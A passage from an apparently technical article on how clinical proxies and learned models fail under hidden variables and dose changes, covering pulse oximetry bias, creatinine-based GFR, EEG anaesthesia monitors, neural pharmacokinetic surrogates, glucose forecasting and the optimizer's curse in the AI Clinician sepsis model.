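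Readings on darker skin are also more scattered. Benner and colleagues used pooled figures from a meta-analysis in which the mean error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. They calculated that when the oximeter shows 94%, the true saturation is below 88% in 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients. The differences in mean error and scatter contribute about equally to this gap. The larger mean error alone would raise the 7% to 10%, and the larger scatter alone would raise it to 11%.

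The calculation assumes that errors have the same distribution at every reading, but Martin and colleagues found that the distribution varies between readings. Even so, averaged over all readings, the calculation implies that undetected low oxygen is 2.1 times as likely in Black patients, close to the 1.84 found directly in the meta-analysis.

### Why darker skin raises the reading

Oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths rather than a single one. For each colour, the detector adds up the whole band, so what the device calculates is

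ΔT / T̄ = ∫ S(λ) m(λ) Δt(λ) dλ / ∫ S(λ) m(λ) t(λ) dλ

Here S is the light emitted at wavelength λ, m is the fraction that gets through the melanin in the skin, t is the fraction that gets through the rest of the finger, and Δt is the change in t with each pulse. m would cancel if the source emitted only one wavelength, but it emits a band, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter wavelengths. The red light that gets through is therefore shifted towards longer wavelengths, where haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. As a result, R falls and the device reports a higher saturation.

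Benner and colleagues attribute the bias to this effect and recommend single-wavelength sources such as lasers. They argue that adding more dark-skinned volunteers to the calibration would not solve the problem, because everyone's readings would still depend on the same line. Fitting that line mostly to people with dark skin would make readings too low for people with light skin and cause false alarms.

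The most direct evidence comes from Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. They first placed a glass slide coated with nail polish in the light path of an artificial finger filled with human blood. The polish shifted the red LED's light by about 7 nanometres, and the LED oximeter then read too high at low saturations. A prototype laser oximeter's readings didn't change. They then tested 18 volunteers, nine with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. One LED model had a mean error of 3.25 points on dark skin and 1.03 on light skin, and another had errors of 3.07 and 2.27. The lasers' errors were 0.26 and −0.01. But the study was small, and four of its five authors worked for the company that owns the laser device.

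A separate group reached a similar conclusion by simulation. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) found that the calibration curve depended on melanin when the source was an LED with a 50-nanometre band, but not when it was an ideal laser. That bandwidth is at the top of the range they give for real oximeters, so a typical device should show a smaller effect.

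They accept the wavelength explanation but not as the only one. They point out that *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (2024) produced different curves for different skin tones without any spread of wavelengths. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, also treated each source as a single wavelength and still found that R fell as melanin increased, though their model was of a probe that measures reflected light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found in live pigs that pigment weakens the response of red light to changes in oxygen, which fits the wavelength explanation but doesn't rule out others.

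The spread of wavelengths is therefore a likely cause of the bias, but nobody has shown how much of it lasers would remove in patients. Benner and colleagues predict that undetected low oxygen would fall by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. However, they got these figures by drawing a straight line through the two groups' average errors and extending it to skin with no melanin.

### Creatinine and muscle

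Kidney function usually means the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood per minute. Measuring it takes hours, because staff have to inject a marker substance and follow its removal. Most laboratories estimate it from creatinine instead, a waste product that muscles release into the blood at a fairly steady rate. When production and removal balance,

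creatinine production ≈ GFR × creatinine concentration

A low concentration can therefore mean that the kidneys work well or that the patient has little muscle. The standard equations contain no measure of muscle and rely on age and sex to account for typical production. In the 2021 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), the estimate for a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL is

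GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 m².

For example, a 60-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.4, which gives an estimated GFR of 58. A long illness then wastes his muscles, so he produces 29% less creatinine, but his kidney function doesn't change. His creatinine settles at 1.0, which is normal for a man, and his estimated GFR rises to 86. If his doctor prescribes a drug that leaves the body only through the kidneys, and doses it in proportion to estimated GFR, he gets about 50% too much.

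The relationship between creatinine and GFR can also change without any change in muscle. When the kidneys suddenly fail, creatinine takes a day or more to build up, so early estimates of GFR are too high. The antibiotic trimethoprim makes estimates too low because it blocks a second route by which the kidneys remove creatinine, which raises the concentration without lowering GFR.

CKD-EPI's 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black, because Black participants in its data had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. But a group average is a poor guide to how much creatinine one person produces, and the higher estimate could delay a Black patient's referral to a specialist. For the man in the example, before his illness, the 2009 equation gave 63 if his record listed him as Black and 54 if it did not. The 2021 equation, which CKD-EPI refitted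 without race, gives 58 either way.

The refit changed the errors but didn't remove them, because creatinine still depended on something the equation didn't measure. In CKD-EPI's validation data, the old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m² in Black participants and 0.5 in other participants. The refitted equation underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in other participants.

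Adding a second proxy helped more. Cells throughout the body produce the protein cystatin C, so its concentration depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. CKD-EPI found that equations with both creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate than those with creatinine alone, and that the errors differed less between Black and other participants. In the man who lost muscle, cystatin C would stay about the same while creatinine fell, and his doctor would see from the gap between the two estimates that something was wrong. But inflammation, steroid treatment and thyroid disease can all change cystatin C without any change in GFR, so a doctor can't tell from a gap which estimate is wrong.

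For dosing, the 2021 change mattered less than one might expect. Many drug labels use a formula from 1976, Cockcroft–Gault, which never included race:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

with a reduction of 15% for women. Because weight is in the formula, it partly allows for lost muscle. If the man in the example weighed 70 kg and lost 8 kg, his result would rise from 56 to 69 mL/min, a smaller error than before but in the same direction. Where a hospital doses by the CKD-EPI estimate instead, the new equation lowers the estimate for Black patients and raises it for others. A Black patient whose estimate falls from 63 to 58 would get a lower dose of any drug with a cut-off at 60. Whether that is safer depends on the patient's true GFR and on whether too much or too little of the drug is the greater danger. For a drug with little room for error, a cystatin C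 test or a direct measurement of GFR is more useful than a choice between creatinine equations.

### Awake but paralysed

During surgery, anaesthetists need to know whether the patient is unconscious, but they can't observe this directly. Many use a monitor that records the brain's electrical activity from the forehead (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) and converts it into an index. The best-known index, the bispectral index (BIS), runs from 0 to 100. The usual target for surgery is 40 to 60, and a value below 40 suggests that the patient is getting more anaesthetic than necessary.

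Many anaesthetics reduce fast electrical activity in the brain, but the electrodes that record this activity also pick up fast signals from the muscles of the face and scalp. In ordinary patients, both signals fade as the anaesthetic takes effect, so an index can appear to track consciousness while partly tracking muscle activity. Muscle relaxants, which anaesthetists use in most general anaesthetics, stop the muscle signals without causing unconsciousness.

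Peter Schuller and his colleagues tested BIS by giving two muscle relaxants, suxamethonium and rocuronium, to ten awake volunteers. A tourniquet kept the relaxant out of one forearm so they could still signal with that hand. According to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, the median BIS fell to 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium, although the EEG was unchanged apart from the loss of muscle and eye-movement signals. Those medians suggest sedation rather than full anaesthesia, but in some volunteers the index stayed below 60 for several minutes, and the lowest values on the two versions of the monitor were 44 and 47. An anaesthetist who relied on those numbers could have given less anaesthetic to someone already awake and unable to move.

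Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller's group later replayed the recordings from these volunteers to the GE Entropy monitor and concluded that it too needs muscle activity to give correct values in an awake person (*Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, 2023). The monitor also gave different results when they replayed the same EEG. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025) found that the Conox's consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials. Overall, 42% of its values during paralysis were in the range that is supposed to indicate anaesthesia.

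Learned classifiers can make the same mistake even when they perform almost perfectly in the usual test. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, analysed recordings from six volunteers in three states: awake, awake but paralysed, and sedated as well as paralysed. They trained classifiers on five-second segments of EEG from five volunteers and tested them on segments from the sixth. As in most research on such measures, the training data had no segments from people who were awake but paralysed. Muscle activity was present in all the "aware" examples and none of the "unaware" ones, so a classifier could separate them by muscle activity alone.

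A classifier using Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how unpredictable the signal is, distinguished ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly, but it classified every awake, paralysed segment as unaware. A classifier using the power of fast brain waves (26 to 45 cycles per second) recognised 1% of these segments as aware. One using alpha power (8 to 13 cycles per second), which has little overlap with muscle signals, recognised 93% of them, but with only six volunteers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%.

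The researchers don't recommend alpha power as a general solution, because different anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently. They also could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because the tourniquet had to come off before sedation began. This matters less for the main finding, since the paralysed volunteers were certainly awake.

Newer depth models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *A Multitask Time–Frequency Deep Learning Approach for Anesthesia Depth Monitoring* (2026) describes a network that predicts BIS from the EEG with a mean absolute error of 3.27. But its error is measured against BIS, so if BIS fell to 45 in someone who was awake and paralysed, a network that matched BIS perfectly would also show 45.

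*Machine learning of EEG spectra classifies unconsciousness during GABAergic anesthesia* (2021) used a better reference, the point at which a person stops responding to stimuli. Its training data came from seven volunteers observed while they received increasing amounts of propofol. The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.99 in three further volunteers and 0.95 to 0.98 in surgical patients on propofol, but 0.88 to 0.92 in patients who received a different anaesthetic, sevoflurane, alone or with propofol. Responsiveness is not a valid reference under full paralysis, because even an awake person can't respond.

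### The variable missing from the inputs

An oxygen reading of 95%, a creatinine of 1.0 and a BIS of 50 are all common values, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag them. In general, no test on the inputs alone can reveal this kind of shift.

All three failures involve a third variable that affects the proxy but isn't among the model's inputs. Call it Z: skin pigment for the oximeter, muscle mass for creatinine, and paralysis for the EEG. The relationship the surrogate learned is an average over Z:

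p(X|H) = Σ p(X|H, Z) p(Z|H)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. The physics and physiology in p(X|H, Z) can stay exactly the same everywhere. What differs is p(Z|H), the mix of skin tones at a given saturation, for example, or the share of awake people who are paralysed. In the usual EEG training data that share is zero.

Adding Z to the inputs turns the measurement shift into a covariate shift, which is easier to handle. But developers have to measure Z itself, and the race coefficient shows the risk of using a rough substitute. They also need training cases that cover the relevant combinations of H and Z, such as low oxygen in people with dark skin.

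Even then, the proxy must carry information about H once Z is known, and some EEG measures may not. When Halder and colleagues added segments from awake, paralysed people to the training data, the model still confused this state with sedation. An anaesthetist who knows the patient is paralysed has good reason to distrust such an index, but still can't tell from it whether the patient is awake.

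## Why can a model that is accurate at the current dose fail at another?

A clinician who changes the dose causes a distribution shift. The patient, the hospital and the assay stay the same, but the model has to estimate exposure at a dose this patient has never taken. Statisticians call this estimate counterfactual, and nobody can check it at the time because blood samples exist only for the dose the patient took.

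The training data also cover each patient only at the dose a clinician prescribed, and clinicians prescribe more to patients who eliminate the drug quickly. The hypothetical drug from the clearance example has a target exposure of 500 mg·h/L a day, so a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h needs 2,000 mg a day and one with a clearance of 8 L/h needs 4,000 mg. If both get the right dose, the hospital's records show the same exposure for both patients even though one takes twice as much, but doubling either patient's dose would double that patient's exposure.

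Epidemiologists call this confounding. Its size is easy to work out here, because exposure is dose divided by clearance:

log AUC = log dose − log clearance

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to log AUC against log dose across many patients. The slope is 1 − s, where s is the slope of log clearance against log dose. If doses were assigned at random, s would be 0 and the line would have the correct slope of 1. If clinicians matched doses perfectly to clearance, s would be 1 and the line would be flat. With s = 0.6, the line implies that doubling a dose raises exposure by only 32%. The line may still predict exposure well in patients whose clinicians choose doses in the usual way, but it can't show how a different dose would change one patient's exposure.

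Blood samples reduce this problem because they carry information about the patient's own clearance. But they also let a model estimate exposure at the current dose accurately without using the dose as an input, because samples taken at that dose reflect the exposure it produces. The tacrolimus equation from Minamisono and colleagues, for example, uses three concentrations and no dose. A neural network that receives the dose can learn to give it little weight, so entering a different dose barely changes the estimate.

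### Simulated patients at two doses

Maurel and colleagues measured the problem in simulated kidney recipients, whose true exposure is known at any dose. Each patient had two visits, at doses between 1 and 8 mg of tacrolimus. The models received three samples and the dose from the first visit, plus a few patient characteristics. They estimated the AUC at that dose and at the second visit's dose. The models were trained on 100 patients and tested on 1,100.

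Lu and colleagues published one of the models in 2021 to predict a patient's response from early data. Maurel and colleagues first trained it on single visits, as its designers had proposed. The model's median error was 11.9% at the observed dose and 60.4% at the alternative dose. Doubling the dose multiplied exposure by about 2.7 in the simulator but by only about 1.3 in the model's estimates.

Confounding can't be the whole explanation. Maurel and colleagues also trained a version of their model that didn't compare visits, on patients whose doses they had drawn at random, and its errors were 9.8% at the current dose and 83.1% at another. During training, the network could predict from the samples without using the dose, so it never learned the dose's effect.

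Maurel and colleagues addressed this by training on pairs of visits. The model has to predict the concentrations at one visit from the samples of the other, so it has to learn what the dose does. This cut their own model's error from 83.1% to 16.4%, and the version they chose, the dose-shift model, reached 13.2% in the main test. When they trained Lu and colleagues' model in the same way and added the patient characteristics, its error fell from 60.4% to 15.9%. However, the 15.9% leaves out one of three training runs, which failed, and they had rebuilt that model from its published description without tuning it. The gap between 15.9% and 13.2% is therefore weak evidence that the dose-shift model has the better design.

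| Method | Median error, observed dose | Median error, alternative dose | Within 20%, alternative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, single visits | 11.9% | 60.4% | 10.3% |
| Lu and colleagues, pairs of visits | 12.7% | 15.9% | 60.0% |
| Dose-shift model | 10.0% | 13.2% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian estimation, correct equations | 7.8% | 9.9% | 79.0% |
| Bayesian estimation, wrong elimination equation | 8.7% | 29.5% | 32.9% |

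For the Bayesian estimates, the team fitted two population models to the same 100 patients. One assumed linear elimination, in which the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. The other assumed saturable elimination, as the simulator did, with the rate

Vmax × C / (Km + C)

Here C is the concentration, Vmax is the maximum elimination rate, and Km is the concentration at which elimination is half as fast.

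During a constant infusion, the drug concentration settles where elimination matches the infusion rate. Suppose Km is 10 ng/mL, the simulator's typical value, and the concentration settles at 5 ng/mL. Elimination is then at a third of its maximum. If a nurse doubles the infusion rate, elimination has to reach two thirds of its maximum, which happens only at 20 ng/mL. A linear model can fit the first concentration perfectly, but it predicts 10 ng/mL after the change.

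An analyst with data from patients at two doses could have found the mistake. When Maurel and colleagues compared the two population models, the one with saturable elimination scored much better on a standard measure of fit. A hospital that adopts a published model without collecting new data at several doses can't make this comparison.

But the 29.5% comes from a simulator that assumed saturable elimination, while the published tacrolimus model assumes linear elimination, so it doesn't measure how wrong Bayesian dosing is for real tacrolimus patients. Maurel and colleagues also point out that dose adjustment alone can make elimination look nonlinear. In the two patients at the start, clearance is twice as high at twice the dose. An analyst with many such records might add an effect of dose on clearance that doesn't exist, so confounding can lead to wrong equations as well as badly trained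 networks.

### Building the effect of a dose into a network

Maurel and colleagues' models are neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network learns how a system changes from moment to moment. An encoder first converts the patient's samples into a latent state z, a short list of numbers that summarises the patient and the drug. A second network, f, gives the rate of change:

dz/dt = f(z)

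A solver uses f to compute how the state changes over time, and a final step converts the state into a concentration curve, from which the software calculates the AUC. The modeler doesn't have to specify compartments or an elimination equation.

The dose-shift model handles a change of dose on the same schedule in four steps:

1. The encoder estimates the starting state z₀ from the samples, the current dose and the patient's characteristics.
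2. Two further networks take the current dose and the new dose, and return a scale γ and a shift β for each number in the state.
3. The model moves the starting state to z₀′ = γz₀ + β, one number at a time.
4. The same f runs forward from z₀′ and produces the concentration curve for the new dose.

During training, one penalty pulls the moved state towards the state that the encoder finds from the patient's other visit. Another penalty keeps the state where it is if the dose doesn't change.

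Because f does not take the dose as an input, it can learn from patients at every dose together. If it did, it could learn different dynamics for each dose from only the patients who had taken that dose, and where clinicians adjust doses, those groups would contain different kinds of patients. In the two-visit test, however, a model that gave f the dose had an error of 13.9%, compared with 13.2% for the dose-shift model. Training on pairs mattered far more than where the dose entered the model.

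The dose-shift model learns to change the state only at the start of a dosing interval, so it can't represent a missed dose or a new schedule. Lu and colleagues had already published a model designed to handle these cases, which adds each dose to the latent state. According to the review *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* (2026), it predicted concentrations of the cancer drug trastuzumab emtansine on an untested schedule substantially better than two other machine-learning methods. But in the protocol of Lu and colleagues' main experiment, the encoder receives samples from patients already on the schedule for which the model has to predict concentrations. When Maurel and colleagues used the model to predict the effect of changing patients' schedules, its median error ranged from 14% to 42% across simulations. One possible reason is that its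 latent state describes both the drug and the patient, so adding a dose can also change the model's description of the patient.

Their own dose-event model divides the latent state into drug coordinates u and physiology coordinates p. A dose of amount a changes only the drug coordinates:

u → u + a × b(p)

where b(p) is a set of numbers that depends on the patient's physiology. Twice the dose therefore adds exactly twice as much to u. Between doses, u follows learned dynamics, with the condition that a patient without any drug stays without it, while p remains constant. To predict a new schedule, the software keeps the patient's p and adds the doses at the new times. A population model makes the same separation between the amount of drug in the body and parameters such as clearance. For a simple change of dose, the dose-event model was slightly less accurate than the dose-shift model, with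 an error of 15.0%.

### Training on adjusted doses

*The Empirical Bayes Variational Autoencoder* (Baaz, Sjöberg and Jirstrand, 2026) describes a neural model whose learned dynamics do take the dose as an input. Its equations assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the dose carries no information about the individual. This holds in a trial that assigns doses at random, but not in a clinic that adjusts them based on blood results.

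Baaz and colleagues try to prevent a related error, in which the encoder treats the effect of a dose as a trait of the patient. They first train the dynamics as if every patient were average for their characteristics, so the dose has to account for the differences between dose groups. They then divide each patient's concentrations by this average prediction before the encoder receives them. The first step is risky if clinicians adjusted the doses, because part of the difference between the groups then comes from the patients.

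Maurel and colleagues compared this model with the dose-event model on Baaz and colleagues' simulated design, in which 100 patients received 400 mg and 100 received 800 mg. Elimination was linear, and each patient had six samples. Doses were assigned at random in one version, while in the other the higher dose went mostly to patients who eliminated the drug quickly. Maurel and colleagues then tested both models on new patients under five regimens absent from the training data.

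The median error of Baaz and colleagues' model rose from 14.4% with random doses to 32.4% with adjusted doses, while that of the dose-event model rose only from 10.9% to 12.3%. The usual check would barely have revealed the problem, since the error of Baaz and colleagues' model on the training regimen rose only from 13.1% to 14.5%. Bayesian estimation with the correct equations had an error of 2.6% with both random and adjusted doses. Its equations fix the effect of a dose in advance, so who received which dose couldn't distort that effect.

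To measure what the networks had learned about the dose, Maurel and colleagues compared the predicted AUCs for the same patient at 850 and 350 mg. True exposure is about 2.4 times as high at the higher dose. After training on adjusted doses, Baaz and colleagues' model predicted only 0.46 of the true ratio, which amounts to about a tenth more exposure at the higher dose. The dose-event model predicted 0.81 of the true ratio.

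A flattened dose response is dangerous because it exaggerates the dose change a patient needs. For patients observed on 400 mg, Baaz and colleagues' model predicted an exposure at 850 mg that was typically 48% too low, compared with 13% for the dose-event model. If a clinician chose 850 mg because the predicted exposure was on target, the true exposure would be almost twice the target. For patients moving from 800 to 350 mg, the predictions were 88% too high, compared with 8% for the dose-event model, and a clinician who relied on them could reduce the dose too far.

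Even with random assignment, groups of this size can still differ by chance. In one randomised training set, the patients on 800 mg happened to eliminate the drug 1.32 times as fast as those on 400 mg. Trained on that set, Baaz and colleagues' model predicted that raising the dose from 350 to 850 mg would increase a patient's exposure by 15%.

The variants that Maurel and colleagues tested suggest that the dose-event model's resistance came from withholding the dose from its encoder, rather than from separating drug from physiology. In this experiment, the encoder received concentrations divided by the dose, but not the dose itself. When it also received the dose, the ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.49 of its true value. A network with the same restriction but no separation kept the ratio at 0.85 of its true value. The separation helped more with changes in the timing of doses, where this other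 network had larger errors.

Dividing by the dose makes sense when exposure is roughly proportional to it, as in this simulation. On the tacrolimus simulator with saturable elimination, the dose-event model's error rose from 17.4% with random doses to 32.7% with adjusted doses. Neither network could learn saturation from patients who had each taken only one dose. Both modeled its effect as a trait of the patients on the higher dose, and overpredicted exposure by about 30% when those patients moved to a lower dose.

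### The next visit of real patients

A real patient cannot take two different doses in the same state of health, so Maurel and colleagues could measure accuracy at an alternative dose only in simulation. As the closest real test, they used each method to predict the AUC at a patient's next clinic visit from the first visit's results and the new dose. They had 91 pairs of consecutive visits from 32 kidney recipients, and the dose changed by at least 20% in 51 of those pairs.

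The researchers first trained their networks on simulated patients alone. They then fine-tuned the networks by continuing the training on real patients, leaving out each patient in turn for testing. For comparison, they also tested two simple assumptions: that the AUC would change in proportion to the dose, and that it would not change.

| Method | Median error, next visit | Median error after a dose change | Bias after a dose change |
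|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-shift model, simulation only | 32.6% | 38.1% | −32.9% |
| Dose-event model, simulation only | 32.0% | 35.4% | −25.7% |
| Dose-shift model, fine-tuned | 21.1% | 22.4% | −5.1% |
| Dose-event model, fine-tuned | 21.6% | 24.4% | −6.6% |
| Bayesian estimation | 24.5% | 25.5% | −21.0% |
| AUC proportional to dose | 24.8% | 26.4% | −22.1% |
| AUC unchanged | 23.4% | 23.4% | +13.7% |

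At the first visit, Bayesian estimation was the most accurate, with an error of 5.2% compared with 8.8% for the fine-tuned networks. At the next visit the networks were more accurate, but their advantage is uncertain. The 95% interval for the fine-tuned dose-shift model runs from 10.6 points better than Bayesian estimation to 2.5 points worse. After a dose change, the fine-tuned model was only about one point better than assuming no change, with an interval from 14 points better to 7 points worse. Even this model estimated AUC to within 20% of the true value for fewer than half of the patients.

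The patients' haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, had also usually risen between visits, and in 82 of the 91 pairs their steroid dose had fallen. From the published effect of haematocrit, Maurel and colleagues calculated that clearance would typically have fallen by 22%. Most dose changes were reductions, and because clearance was lower, exposure fell proportionally less than the dose. Bayesian estimation used the old clearance, so it predicted too little exposure.

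Fine-tuning removed most of that bias, but not necessarily by improving the dose response. A network could have learned that clearance tends to fall after a transplant. It could also have learned to underestimate the effect of dose, because lower doses and lower clearance occurred together in the training pairs. Either would improve predictions for similar patients in the same trial, but the second would be harmful for a patient whose clearance was stable.

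The uncertainty estimates were unreliable too. In the two-visit simulation, the dose-shift model's 95% intervals at the alternative dose contained the true AUC for only 46% of patients. Maurel and colleagues found that a different training setting could raise coverage to 70% on a similar group. They say the intervals need recalibration before anyone uses the model to choose a dose, and that recommendations should stay within the range of doses in the training data.

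### Insulin and meals

Diabetes researchers have found the same confounding with different models. People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose, usually with meals and in proportion to the carbohydrate they are about to eat. Carbohydrate raises glucose, so in their records a large insulin dose often comes just before a rise in glucose.

In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) compared an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with the forecasting method in Loop, an open-source insulin-delivery system that models the effects of insulin and carbohydrate separately. The researchers simulated ten adults who followed the usual formula for mealtime insulin, with some errors in counting carbohydrate. On these data, the LSTM's forecasts half an hour ahead had a root-mean-square error of 11.6 mg/dL, compared with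 18.5 mg/dL for Loop's.

Choosing an insulin dose requires longer forecasts, because insulin acts slowly, and forecasts for doses the patient would not normally take. Four hours ahead, the LSTM's error was 22.7 for combinations of insulin and carbohydrate like those in its training data, but 62.8 for other combinations. Loop's errors were 48.7 and 50.4, respectively. For insulin without food, the LSTM tended to predict a rise in glucose. When Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to choose mealtime doses, the virtual patients typically spent 77% of the time in the target range with the LSTM and 86% with Loop. They also spent more time with dangerously low glucose with the LSTM.

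Lee and colleagues expect networks that learn the separate effects of food and insulin to eventually overtake equation-based systems like Loop. They also note that insulin and carbohydrate may be less closely linked in data from automated insulin delivery.

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) compares two LSTMs trained on six weeks of real data from one patient. One included a fixed processing step to help it learn the correct effects of insulin and food. Their errors in predicting glucose half an hour ahead were almost identical, at 21.7 mg/dL with the step and 21.4 mg/dL without it. However, the network without the step had learned that insulin raises glucose, the opposite of its real effect.

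Prendin and colleagues then used both networks to recommend extra insulin in five periods after meals, and simulated how the patient would have responded. The network without the processing step never recommended extra insulin. Following recommendations based on the other network's half-hour forecasts raised time in the target range from 60.9% to 80.7%. These results show that a model with the wrong dose response can score better on the usual accuracy test, though one patient and five meals are too few to show how common the problem is.

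### Using an equation for the dose

Another option is to keep the dose out of the network. *Deep compartment models* (2022) proposes a hybrid in which a network estimates the patient's volume of distribution V and elimination rate k, and an ordinary pharmacokinetic equation calculates the concentration. For a single injection of dose D, the simplest version is

C(t) = (D / V) × e^(−kt)

Doubling D doubles the concentration at every moment, regardless of which patients received high doses in the training data. Confounding could still affect the estimates of V and k.

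Networks that treat the dose as just another input have no such guarantee. *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics* (2022) tried this for the blood thinner warfarin, using age, sex, dose and time as inputs, and judged the approach unreliable. *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations* (2024) argues that a model needs to use the dose causally, and that neural differential equations can do this if each dose acts directly on the latent state.

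The hybrid can still fail if its equation is wrong. The equation above assumes linear elimination, so in the infusion example it would predict 10 ng/mL after the rate doubled, when the true concentration would be 20 ng/mL. Training on more patients would improve the estimates of V and k but would not correct this prediction.

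## What happens when software searches a learned surrogate for the best dose?

Maurel and colleagues used their models to make predictions for one new dose per patient. Dosing software may instead compare many doses and recommend the one with the best predicted result. This adds a source of error, because the dose with the best prediction is often one the model has overrated.

Suppose a model's estimate of each dose's benefit is the true benefit plus an error that averages zero. If a clinician picks a dose before seeing the estimates, the estimate for that dose is right on average. But if software picks the dose with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, because a dose is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

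Take ten equally good doses whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The software picks the dose with the largest error. All ten errors lie below z with probability Φ(z)¹⁰, so the average of the largest is

∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The chosen dose therefore looks 1.54 better than it is. With 100 such doses the figure would be 2.51, although neighbouring doses usually share some of their error, so a finer search adds less than this suggests. The choice itself does no harm here, since all the doses are equally good, but the clinician will expect an improvement that never comes.

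The effect is more dangerous when some doses have much less data than others. Suppose clinicians have used eight of the ten doses often and two rarely, with 36 times as many patients on each common dose. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so they might have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the common doses and 3 for the rare ones. Let M be the largest of the eight common errors. A rare dose wins unless both rare errors are below M:

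P(rare dose chosen) = 1 − E[Φ(M/3)²] ≈ 0.65

A random choice would be a rare dose 20% of the time. On average, the chosen dose looks about 2.3 better than it is, compared with 0.7 if the software could choose only among the common doses. Even if both rare doses were worse than the others by 1, the software would choose one of them 49% of the time.

A population pharmacokinetic model is less prone to this effect. It calculates exposure at every dose from a single clearance estimate, so an error in clearance changes all the predictions by the same percentage, and comparing more doses doesn't make the error worse. A flexible network, or a table of outcomes from past records, can make a different error at each dose.

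Shrinkage can also help. If true benefits vary between doses with a standard deviation of 1, the formula for k gives 0.8 for a common dose and 0.1 for a rare one. An estimate 3 above average for a rare dose shrinks to 0.3 above average, while an estimate 1 above average for a common dose shrinks to 0.8 above, so the software chooses the common dose. As in the clearance example, this works only if the assumed average and spread are right.

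### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors give patients fluids through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to use. In a well-known 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented software that recommended doses of both. They built it from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that earns the highest long-term reward.

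They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston hospital, 80% of them for training. The system worked in four steps:

1. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign each block to one of 750 patient states.
2. It divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 combinations.
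3. It counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination.
4. It used these counts to find the combination with the highest expected reward in each state. Survival earned +100 and death −100.

The patient's state is a hidden quantity here, and the 48 variables are its proxies. The fourth step solves

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of state s, a is a dose combination, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and R is the reward on arrival. The factor γ, here 0.99, reduces the value of later rewards slightly. The selection effect enters through the maximum. If a lucky error makes one combination look good, it raises the value of that state, and then the value of every earlier state that can lead to it.

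The developers knew that rare actions were risky, so they excluded transitions with fewer than five examples, but five is still very few. Suppose five patients in one state received the same combination, and its true mortality is 40%. There is an 8% chance that all five survived, which would make the combination look perfect. With ten such combinations in that state, the chance that at least one looked perfect would be 55%.

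Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the system, chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on the remaining Boston records, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, but this is weak evidence because the patients whose doses differed may have been sicker to begin with.

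The estimate of 84.5 also looks too high. If every record ran for the full 18 blocks, survival would be worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, so the clinicians would score (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3, or about 57, as the developers found. By the same rough calculation, a score of 84.5 means almost nobody would die. Using separate test data protected against choosing one of the 500 versions because it scored well by luck, but not against a flaw in the scoring method.

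### Scoring a treatment rule from past records

The developers could not try the system on patients, so they estimated its value from the records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Their method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the doctors' choices resemble the recommendations. Each patient's weight is a product over the time steps:

w = Π πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

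Here πₑ is the probability that the new rule chooses the recorded action, and π_b is the probability that the doctors chose it. The developers let their rule choose its recommended combination 99% of the time and split the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24. Suppose doctors chose the recommended combination half the time and one particular alternative a quarter of the time. A single block with that alternative would make the patient's weight about 1,200 times smaller than if the doctors had chosen the recommended combination in that block.

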